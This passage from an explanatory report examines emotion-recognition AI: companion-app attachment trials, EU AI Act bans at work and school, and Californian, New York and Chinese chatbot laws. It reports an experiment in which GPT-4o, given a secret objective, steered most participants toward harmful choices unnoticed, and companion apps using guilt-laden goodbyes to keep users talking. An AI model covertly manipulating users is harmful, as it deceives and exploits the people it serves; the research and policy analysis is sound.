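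Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest, where people seem to have found the model overbearing. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than that moderate level. Companies that compare replies in short tests would overestimate how much people will like a warm model a month later.

Participants could easily tell when the model had access to their earlier chats, but this memory made little difference to their attachment or well-being. Warm versions without memory still seemed personalised to people. These results count against the idea that people become attached to a companion mainly because it knows a lot about them, at least over four weeks.

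The only group in the trial that went without AI for the month was a separate one that had a single conversation at the start, and participants were not randomly assigned to it. The trial also used a general model with ordinary adults, rather than a commercial companion with lonely adults. Some users may benefit much more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. A survey cannot confirm that, but anyone who wants to make these apps less engaging should take the claim seriously.

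### Chatbots with a hidden objective

A company could also use a trusted chatbot to influence decisions outside the app. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* with 233 participants, who considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the good option was dealing with the situation actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

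Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The first version had instructions to help. The second had a secret objective of steering the participant to a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional problems, 12.8% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the helpful version, compared with 42.3% after the secretly manipulative one and 41.5% after the one with the list of tactics. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the secretly manipulative one, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

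Few participants noticed the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% described the manipulative versions as helpful. In the emotional problems, fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although nobody had asked them about it directly. Someone who is upset about her manager and asks a companion what to do is in much the same position, but the participants were considering imaginary situations and had nothing to lose, so the percentages may not carry over to her. The experiment shows that a company could manipulate users this way, but it isn't evidence that any company does, because the researchers instructed the model to manipulate people.

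The list of tactics added almost nothing, so GPT-4o apparently didn't need instruction in psychology to manipulate participants once it had a harmful objective. It is unclear how much of the effect came from using information about the participant, because no version had the harmful objective without that information. All three versions received the participant's personality scores, and both manipulative versions also had instructions to think about the participant's emotions and vulnerabilities before replying.

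### Selling to a mood

Advertisers were interested in people's moods before today's companion apps existed. Responding to the 2017 leak about teenagers' low moods, Facebook said a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It said the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, later contradicted this. She told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared that information with advertisers. A girl who deleted a selfie, for example, might see an advertisement for a beauty product. Meta, as the company is now called, rejected her testimony as false.

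Her account is direct testimony, and Facebook has an obvious interest in denying it, but she was also in a bitter public dispute with the company. Even if she is right, the practice shows only that Facebook and its advertisers believed moods were worth money, not how many more products they sold by timing ads to bad moods.

### How much reading a mood adds

The evidence that chatbots can manipulate people is stronger than the evidence that reading their emotions makes the manipulation more effective. Companion apps use emotional pressure when users say goodbye, and the same messages prolong conversations in experiments. A model with a hidden objective can change people's stated choices. But none of these experiments compared a manipulative system that had an estimate of the user's mood with one that didn't.

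*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compared two chatbots, only one of which was sensitive to users' emotions. People rated the emotion-sensitive one as more trustworthy and understanding, and were more willing to use it again. Trust and repeat visits are equally useful to a company whether it wants to exploit its users or help them. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent about 36 seconds a day longer with the voice that reflected their emotions than with the neutral one, but that voice was also livelier, which may explain the difference.

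It is unknown how much more likely a particular person is to accept an offer when she feels low. The earlier subscription example assumed that a woman was five times as likely to accept on a bad evening. If the real ratio is five, even a mediocre mood detector is worth having. If it is close to one, a perfect detector would barely increase sales, and the company would do just as well with a clever message when users say goodbye.

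An experiment could measure this without selling anything harmful. Researchers could give every participant the same companion and the same offer of a cheap extra feature, then randomly assign them to receive the offer either on a random evening or on one when the software estimated that their mood was low. Participants would also report how they felt, so the researchers could separate the effect of mood from the software's errors in estimating it. A companion company already has the users, offers and conversations, and could run most of this test now, probably without its users knowing.

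## Banning emotion recognition at work and at school

People who dislike a companion app can delete it, but an employee who refuses to let her employer's software score her voice may lose her job, and a pupil who dislikes a classroom camera usually has to sit in front of it. Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2, 2025. The ban does not stop shops from inferring their customers' emotions or companion apps from inferring their users' emotions.

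The European Commission did not include this ban in its original 2021 proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies responded that using AI to infer emotions was "highly undesirable" and wanted it generally prohibited, with exceptions for specific uses in health or research. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog article *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* traces the workplace ban to amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Parliament's version also covered law enforcement and border management, but the ban in the final law does not.

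### What the law prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) applies to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in "the areas of workplace and education institutions". In February 2025 the Commission explained how it interprets this wording. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

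1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. It is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

Under the first condition, the provider (the software company) can break the law by selling the system, and the deployer (the employer) can break it by using the system. Consent is not an exception, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by asking staff to agree.

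The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that work from biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or behaviour. The ban's wording does not include this limit, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system elsewhere does. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2, 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a retailer with a turnover of €10 billion could in principle have to pay €700 million.

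### Two reasons that support different rules

The EU gives two reasons for the ban in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles. The first is that the science is weak. Recital 44 cites the limited reliability, specificity and generalisability of emotion recognition, three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be assessing, which could lead to unfair treatment.

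Weak science alone does not explain why the EU banned emotion recognition only at work and at school, since a camera that misreads a cashier's emotions will also misread her customers'. If it were the only reason, the EU should have promised to lift the ban for any product that passed a good test. The safety exception would also be hard to defend, because software that cannot recognise anxiety in an office is unlikely to recognise it near dangerous chemicals.

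If unequal power were the only reason for the ban, accuracy would not matter, because even a perfectly accurate system would let a manager give the worst shifts to the nurses who were afraid of losing their jobs. The ban would also have to cover written messages, since a manager who learns that an employee is unhappy gains the same advantage whether he learns it from a chat or from her voice. And it would have to cover other people who cannot easily refuse, such as asylum seekers and prisoners.

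The ban is a compromise between these two rules. It applies in places where power is unequal, and it has no accuracy threshold, so a more accurate product would still be illegal. The ban covers only biometric data, which fits the scientific reason more closely, since most of the sceptics' evidence concerns faces and bodies. But Lv and colleagues found that language models also do badly at recognising emotions that people hide in writing, so the science does not fully explain this limit either.

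The reason a government gives for the ban affects how long it will last. Suppose a company showed that its software agreed with employees' own reports of their feelings 95% of the time. The scientific reason for the ban would largely disappear, and a government that had relied on it would have trouble explaining why the product was still illegal. The argument from power is the better basis for a permanent ban because it would be at least as strong as before.

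### A smile is legal and happiness is not

The AI Act lets an employer use AI to detect an obvious expression, gesture or movement, but not to infer an emotion from it. The table takes cases from the Commission's guidelines and pairs those the ban covers with those it doesn't, for this limit and the ban's others.

| Setting | Outside the ban | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Counting how often a newsreader smiles at the camera | Concluding from a frown that an employee is angry with customers |
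| Bodily states | Detecting that a pilot or driver is tired | Monitoring employees' general stress levels |
| Keyboards | Judging the tone of a written article | Inferring emotions from how someone types |
| Online exams | Tracking a student's eyes to catch cheating | Using the same tracker to detect anxiety |
| Language lessons | An emotion-reading app that someone uses outside any school | The same app when a school requires it |
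| Shops | Looking for customers who may be about to commit a robbery | Tracking whether staff are happy |

The first pair matches the sceptics' distinction between measuring a lowered brow and reporting "angry: 0.83". The distinction makes sense scientifically, but it protects employees less than it seems to. An employer who counted smiles could set a target of 200 a day and pay a bonus for reaching it. Staff would then have to act cheerful for a camera all day, even though the software never inferred that anyone was happy.

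According to Wolters Kluwer, the Electronic Privacy Information Center raised a similar worry with the Dutch data protection authority, that developers might claim their software only detects expressions even though it also infers people's states of mind. The Commission has ruled out one form of relabelling by treating an "angry attitude" as an emotion. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission takes the same position in its 2026 guidance on high-risk systems.

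Tiredness and pain are outside the ban because the Act treats them as physical states. Stress is harder to classify, since it has both physical and mental symptoms and the Act does not mention it. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission sees stress as an emotion, because the Commission does not allow general stress monitoring at work. Products that detect physical states can use much the same hardware as products that detect emotions. Wolters Kluwer mentions a headband that uses brain waves to measure fatigue and detect microsleeps. It is legal if an employer has a good enough safety reason and follows other laws. If the manufacturer added a "boredom" score based on the same brain waves, the ban would normally apply.

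The Act is also unclear about whether the ban covers intentions. Its definition of emotion recognition includes them, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether an employer could use software that predicts from an employee's face in video calls that she is planning to resign. The Commission and the Dutch authority both read the ban as covering intentions. That is sensible, because an employer would usually care about an employee's unhappiness because she might resign. But a company facing a large fine could still argue in court that the ban covers only emotions.

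### Home offices, job interviews and classrooms

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, warehouses, cars, building sites and virtual spaces. The ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. An employer may not use software to monitor the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even if the aim is to prevent conflict. The Dutch authority explicitly includes people working from home.

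The ban also covers job applicants because, according to the Commission, the imbalance of power already exists when someone applies. Employers therefore may not use an applicant's face or tone of voice to score emotion, and the same applies during a new employee's probation. The ban does not cover software that scores only the content of an applicant's answers, although the Act classes many other recruitment systems as high-risk.

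In education, the ban applies to public and private institutions and to students of any age, online or in person. It also covers vocational training and admissions tests. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers. The Commission also treats inferring students' interest and attention as a banned use, although people do not usually call attention an emotion. A school may still use software to detect that students are talking to each other during an online lecture.

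The Commission allows schools to use emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect anyone's marks or certificates. It treats training at work in a similar way. These uses resemble the interview coach that Kumar and colleagues approved of, because they benefit the person whose emotions are read. But Article 5(1)(f) of the Act makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court might disagree with the Commission.

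### One call, two voices

In a call centre, the same software can be legal to use on one person and illegal to use on another. Suppose a customer phones about a bill that is wrong for the third time. The company records her and the agent on separate audio channels, and its software scores the emotion in both voices.

Article 5(1)(f) does not prohibit software from analysing the customer's channel, reporting "angry: 0.8", and showing the agent a message that suggests an apology and a refund. The Commission even lists helping employees cope with angry customers as an example of a use outside the ban. But it is illegal for the software to analyse the agent's channel, report "irritated: 0.6", and send that score to her manager, whether or not she is actually irritated.

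The company may want to keep the agent's scores for training. The Commission would allow this only if the human resources department does not receive them and they have no effect on her assessment, promotion or working relationship. That would be difficult in a small call centre, where her trainer may also decide on her contract.

The ban still allows other measurements of the agent. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center’s Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* distinguishes emotion recognition from software that measures silences, interruptions and call length, and from sentiment analysis that classes the words as positive, negative or neutral. The company could therefore switch off the voice scores and have a language model judge from a transcript alone whether the agent sounded impatient, which might give the manager much the same report.

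At least one emotion AI company thinks this workaround may fail. Blueskeye's *Transcripts are biometric data according to the EU AI Act* argues that a transcript could be biometric data under the Act because it comes from technical processing of a voice and preserves information about how a person behaves. The Commission's own example of text outside the ban is a written article, so it doesn't directly address this argument. But if any text that reveals behaviour were biometric, almost all personal writing would be, and the Commission's distinction between words and typing rhythm would make little sense.

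The customer's scores can also affect the agent. Suppose the software flags 30 of 100 callers as angry for an agent who handles cancellations, but only 8 of 100 for a colleague who takes new orders. A manager who ranked them by their customers' anger would penalise the first agent for having the harder job, even though the software had never analysed her voice. The Commission holds deployers responsible for protecting employees from adverse effects when a system aimed at other people also captures employees. It is less clear whether the ban covers a manager who judges staff by their customers' emotions.

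The customer may not have much power either. If she is behind on her payments and no other company will supply her electricity, she can't realistically avoid the company's software by hanging up. The ban doesn't cover her, even though the EU's second reason for protecting the agent partly applies to her too.

Data protection law may still prohibit uses of emotion recognition that the AI Act permits. In 2022, three years before the ban took effect, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in voice recordings. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The authority also stressed that employees needed a separate assessment because of their subordinate position.

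The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. Text analysis could perhaps be challenged on the same basis, since a transcript linked to a named agent is also personal data. An employer that scores transcripts for impatience therefore needs a legal basis under the GDPR, but whether it has one must be decided case by case, and it does not face an outright ban.

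### The postponed rules for everything else

The AI Act treats every emotion recognition system outside the ban as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, make human oversight possible and state how accurate the systems are. A statement of accuracy would be useful only if it named the ground truth used to measure it.

Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the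 original deadline.

The EU says that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than it had expected. That is a fair reason to postpone detailed requirements, since a company cannot easily follow an unfinished standard. But the systems were already in use. *EU AI Act Deadline* (Scott, 2026) described contact centres whose software scored customers' sentiment in real time, flagged frustrated callers and predicted from their tone of voice whether they would leave. The delay gave these companies 16 more months in which the Act's high-risk rules do not require them to show that such scores are accurate.

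The Act also exempts systems from most of the high-risk rules if they reach the market before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change the design as little as possible.

### What people have to be told

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to inform anyone they expose to emotion recognition. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The European Commission says people increasingly encounter the technology without knowing it.

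The European Commission published detailed advice on July 20 in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). At that point it had approved only a draft, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said that the guidelines would apply after translation and formal adoption. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted, though the duty did not depend on their adoption. The guidelines are especially important for emotion recognition because the EU's code of practice on transparency does not cover Article 50(3), as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out.

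Deployers have to inform everyone whose emotions the system analyses, including children, no later than their first exposure to it. They can do so in writing, aloud or with a standard icon, as long as the notice is clear and accessible to people with disabilities. The Commission gives the example of a message, shown before a computer game starts, telling the player that the game records her face to capture her emotions. The duty also applies when a company analyses recordings later, as when a call centre analyses calls after they have ended.

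Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, but not why. Data protection law may require them to explain the purpose. The Commission's guidelines do not call for deployers to tell people their scores either. A customer might hear "our software analyses the emotions in your voice" before the agent answers, and never learn that the software rated her as angry or that the rating led to her refund.

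This reduces the emotional asymmetry only a little. The notice may also change how she behaves. If customers discover that angry callers get refunds, some will start shouting, and the software will become less reliable at detecting who is really upset.

Notice is not required for systems that the law permits authorities to use to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards. The Commission says this exception is easier to meet than the others in Article 50, which require a law that explicitly authorises use without notice. For emotion recognition, it is enough that the rules on police powers permit it. The police have more power over a suspect than most employers have over their staff, so the argument from unequal power would favour stricter rules here. Some investigations may depend on secrecy, but that does not show that the software can identify dangerous people.

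Giving notice also does not make a banned system legal. An employer that put up a sign about emotion-reading cameras in a staff room would still break Article 5(1)(f).

### Safety, illness and lost benefits

The ban may prevent real benefits. Picard recalled a woman whose severe stress no one around her had noticed. An employer that wanted to help such a person could not give its staff wristbands meant to detect burnout or depression, because the Commission does not count this as a medical use. It limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices.

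The Commission does allow emotion recognition that helps autistic employees or students. This could include glasses like those in the Superpower Glass trial. But a school that wanted to try a promising research prototype might have to wait until the manufacturer had certified it, and a small developer may not be able to afford certification.

The case for burnout detection is weaker. An employer could use an anonymous survey, reduce workloads or pay for employees to see a doctor in confidence, all without continuously recording anyone's heart rate. The Commission also notes that continuous monitoring by wearable devices can increase stress at work. Under the ban, the woman could still buy her own watch and keep the results to herself.

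The safety exception is more persuasive, though it could easily be stretched. The Commission gives the example of people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals and could cause an accident if they were highly stressed or concentrating poorly. An employer may measure stress and concentration if there is a specific danger, no less intrusive method would work, and the monitoring is limited to the people and times that require it. The employer may not reuse the data to judge anyone's performance. "Safety" here means protecting life and health, so a shop could not use the exception to check its staff for signs of guilt after a theft.

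But a manager who has seen that a crane operator was distracted on three mornings cannot forget it when choosing whom to promote. Sending the alert only to the operator, and perhaps stopping the crane, would be safer than giving the manager a record. An employer would also need evidence that the system works, since body sensors like those in Argasiński's rescue exercise could miss a worker who was too upset to concentrate.

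Many employers can easily comply with the ban by switching the feature off. Compliance is harder when inferring emotions is only a secondary function of the software. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the ban covers a meeting tool that mainly produces transcripts but can also infer emotions. General voice models make the problem worse, because the Act's definition depends on the system's purpose, and a model that responds to an employee's mood may not produce an emotion label that a regulator could find.

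A dispute over definitions could weaken the ban much more than any of this. Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition omits that requirement, and the Commission relies on this broader definition. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under a recital of the Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the Court of Justice adopted the narrower meaning, a camera system that could detect a frown but not tell employees apart might fall outside the ban. That would be strange, because a supervisor could usually tell whose frown it was from where the employee was sitting.

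### Enforcement and employers' continuing interest

The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement of the Act's prohibitions as highly fragmented, because each country designates its own authorities. Employees may also find violations hard to detect, since they can see a camera but not whether its software counts smiles or infers happiness. They may also hesitate to complain about their employer. An authority would have to inspect the system's outputs and settings, as well as the company's description of it.

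Demand for emotion recognition at work has not disappeared. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, a trade press article, reported that vendors were still selling it 14 months after the ban began. Wolters Kluwer describes earbuds, chest straps and sensors inside hard hats that are marketed as measuring workers' attention, stress or job satisfaction. In August 2026, the Irish Times reported on patents in this area, though many patented ideas never become products.

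California now has its own law, AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It carries a penalty of up to $500 per violation. How much this deters a large employer depends on what counts as one violation. For a call centre with 1,000 agents, the maximum penalty would be $500,000 if each agent counted as one violation. If each call counted separately and every agent took 40 calls a day, the maximum would reach $20 million in one day. The EU's maximum fine does not depend on such a count, but an authority has to decide how much of it to impose.

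The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through digital labour platforms. It forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data is biometric. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. A delivery company covered by it could not score a courier's messages for frustration, but an ordinary employer could do this to an office worker without breaking Article 5(1)(f).

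There seems to be little reason to give couriers this protection but not office workers. The AI Act lets member states adopt rules that protect workers better, and employers and unions can also agree on stricter rules. The Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission is due to propose in December 2026, could extend the platform rule to all workers. A rule covering emotional data from any source would also spare regulators from deciding whether a transcript is part of someone's voice.

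## Safeguards for companion apps and other consumer products

EU law gives the woman who lost her project more protection from emotion-reading software at work than at home. Her employer may not use software to infer emotions from her voice, but a companion app may if the company informs her.

Users of a companion app cannot see whether it has feelings, what it has concluded about their own, or what the company does with that conclusion. Notices that they are talking to a machine address the first problem. A screen that shows users the inferred emotion and lets them correct it addresses the second. Rules on manipulation, advertising and pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye address the third, and outside auditors can check whether the company follows them.

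### What European regulators must prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Both apply to products that people use at home. The Future of Privacy Forum lists four conditions for the ban on manipulation, taken from the European Commission's guidelines:

1. Someone markets, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
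3. The techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, so that she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. Her decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An authority also has to show a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The line "before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people talking for an average of 82 extra seconds in the farewell experiment. Because it exploits curiosity, it might well count as a manipulative technique. But the Commission also requires a substantial effect on behaviour, and staying about a minute longer does nobody significant harm. An authority taking action over the line could argue that the harm builds up, because the guidelines take account of cumulative effects, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. It would then need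 evidence about months of use, and the month-long trials so far have found little change in the average user's well-being.

In the earlier invented example of an offer timed for a low mood, a woman accepted an expensive subscription 10% of the time on low evenings and 2% on ordinary ones. If those figures were right, eight of every ten sales on low evenings would not have happened on ordinary ones. That would be good evidence that the timing caused most of those sales, but only the company has the data to calculate it. The authority would still have to show that paying for the subscription was a significant harm, which is easier if the buyer was already in debt.

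Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission thinks it can apply even if a company did not intend the manipulation, unless the effect is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. A company therefore could not defend its app's guilt-inducing goodbyes simply by saying that the model had picked them up from romantic fiction.

Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges, and a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The article does not list loneliness, grief or heartbreak, although these are the states a companion app is best placed to detect. A user with severe depression might qualify through disability, but a user whose partner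 left last week probably would not. That user's case would fall under Article 5(1)(a), which requires a manipulative or deceptive technique.

Neither ban prohibits mood reading itself. The guidelines accept a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, if it avoids exposing them to too much depressing material. They also exclude from the bans systems that appeal to emotions openly and give accurate information. In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The bans may deter the worst products, such as chatbots that promote self-harm, an example the Bundesnetzagentur gives, but they are poorly suited to stopping an app that mildly manipulates its users every night.

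### California's two laws

California regulates particular features of companion chatbots, so its authorities do not have to prove that each one caused significant harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's first law on these chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243*, on October 13, 2025. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators also need a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

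The law does not cover simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user, such as a kitchen speaker that sets timers. It probably does cover a voice companion that asks the user about yesterday's meeting.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same month. In his veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces, he objected to "such broad restrictions" on children's use of conversational AI. On September 10, 2026, he signed a compromise, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Raine had received tips from ChatGPT before his death and that OpenAI supported the law.

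The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets defaults for users under 18 that only a parent can change. From July 1, 2027, a companion may not carry information from one conversation into later ones or send push notifications. A child may talk to it for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop it from doing any of the following with a child:

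- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going

The evidence for these rules varies. The rule on breaks targets a practice that De Freitas and colleagues measured directly. "You're leaving already?" would probably violate it, though a company might argue that "I want to say one more thing" does not discourage anyone from leaving. An analysis of the earlier bill, California Legislature's *SB 243*, describes another such practice, chatbots sending "I miss you" to users who have gone quiet. A child who has closed the app would not get that message on her screen if push notifications were off.

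The evidence for limiting memory is weaker. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier chats had little effect on how attached people became, and a warmer manner had a larger effect. Their participants were adults who used the chatbot for a few minutes a day, so children may react differently. Turning memory off still has a clear privacy benefit, because the company has less reason to keep a record of a child's bad days.

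Adam's Law protects adults much less than children. An operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the children's protections, so some adults may get those protections when a company chooses not to check ages. Otherwise, adults in California have the notice that the chatbot is artificial and the crisis protocol, but neither law prohibits a companion chatbot from pleading with them to stay.

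The changeover may also leave children with fewer protections for the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes the older rules for minors, which included reminders to take a break, and the amended section has no delayed start date of its own. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so unless another provision prevents it, the older rules would end in January, six months before the new protections start in July.

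### New York and China

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and applies to users of any age. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

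China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published much more demanding draft rules on human-like AI interaction in December 2025. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. A person would have to take over any conversation in which a user explicitly raised suicide. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave.

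All of these rules combine measures that require estimating the user's feelings with measures that don't. A two-hour reminder requires only a clock, and a ban on clingy goodbyes requires only changing the replies. Assessing "dependence" requires a lot of information about the user's life, because two hours of conversation may be a sign of trouble for one person and a pleasant evening for another who is recovering from surgery.

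### Telling people what they already know

*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), an audio report for Tech Policy Press, reports that legislators in nearly every US state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, and that most of the bills focus on disclosing to users that the chatbot is a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in the report that nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it "doesn't change how our brain works in response".

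Karpas compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew it was a toy and became attached to it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued at the time that people respond to anything that seems to need their care, whether or not it understands them.

That fits the interviews by Cao and colleagues, whose participants mostly confided in chatbots without believing in their empathy. A reminder every three hours also comes too late for most conversations. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, so a participant could have gone the whole month without seeing a reminder.

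Notices that the user is talking to an AI are still worth having. A young child may not understand what a chatbot is, a caller may mistake a good synthetic voice for a person's, and the notices cost the company almost nothing. But they disclose the fact that users already understand best, and leave out the app's estimate of the user's mood and what that estimate is for. An adult would learn something new from a notice that said "This app has estimated that you are sad and may use this to choose what to offer you."

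California's rule against claims of emotion changes what the companion says to a child instead of adding a warning. But Anthropic's researchers warned that a model trained to suppress emotional language might learn to conceal the underlying patterns. The law does not require a companion to deny having emotions, so a company could comply by training it to answer a child's question with "nobody knows for certain, and I shouldn't tell you that I do".

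### A duty to read more closely

An app can refer a suicidal user to a helpline only if it has some way of recognising that she is suicidal. Laws that require such referrals therefore require the app to analyse its users, and the analysis must be closer if the app has to detect risk earlier or from subtler signs.

California's first law requires the least monitoring. Companies must refer a user to crisis services when she "expresses" suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot already has to process her words to reply. CalMatters (2025) describes this as requiring companies to monitor chats for signs of suicidal ideation, and *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) calls it a duty to "detect, remove, and respond". Neither description means that a company must score her tone of voice.

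Adam's Law requires more of an operator that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. The operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. Under the text, the crisis line alone is enough, although Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents. An operator may notify a parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child. To judge that risk, it would need to know something about the family, such as whether the father is violent, and it would have to learn this from what the child has said.

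The case for these duties is strong. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so a chatbot conversation may contain the only sign of a crisis. The California Senate quotes Adam Raine's parents, who say that companies released powerful companions to children with "vastly inadequate" protections. A company that analyses a user's mood well enough to keep her talking has little excuse for ignoring the same signals when she is in danger. Without a legal duty, it might act on those signals only when doing so was profitable.

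Detecting users in danger raises a privacy problem because the detector has to analyse every user's messages to find those few people. Messages that signal danger are rare, so most of its alarms will be false. A false alarm is a minor nuisance if it only shows someone a helpline number, but telling a 15-year-old's parents what she has been discussing at night is a serious and irreversible breach of her confidence.

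Record-keeping requirements make this worse. Adam's Law requires an operator to keep a child's account and the relevant records for at least three years once it has notified a parent, or knows that the child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. Investigators and grieving parents have good reason to want those records, but a girl who recovers at 16 may be 19 before the company can erase what she wrote during the crisis.

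Users may also confide less if they know someone might find out. The law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. The warning is fair to the child, but it could lead her to hide her thoughts from the app, even if she confides in no one else, or to move to an app that ignores the rules. Nobody has measured how many children would respond in either way. A good study would compare how often users mention self-harm with and without the warning, and how many then accept help.

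The two cases conflict less if the company assesses users' emotions only as much as each response requires. A user's explicit words are enough to justify asking a question and giving a helpline number, and neither requires a permanent mood score for every user. Time limits and ordinary goodbyes are blunt safeguards against dependence, but they protect people without requiring the company to work out how lonely they are. A continuous assessment like the one in the Chinese draft gives the provider the information it would need to exploit a dependent user, so it would be hard to justify without strict limits on its use and evidence that the interventions work.

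### Affective sovereignty

*Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Kim, 2026), by emotion AI researcher Ryan Kim, starts from the case of a job candidate who received a company's automated rejection with a low score for "enthusiasm." She said she had been nervous and that people in her culture show respect through restraint, but she had no way to contest the score.

Kim's answer is "affective sovereignty", the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. Kim wants engineers to build this right into what a system minimises. In outline:

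total cost = prediction error + a × overriding the user + b × manipulating the user

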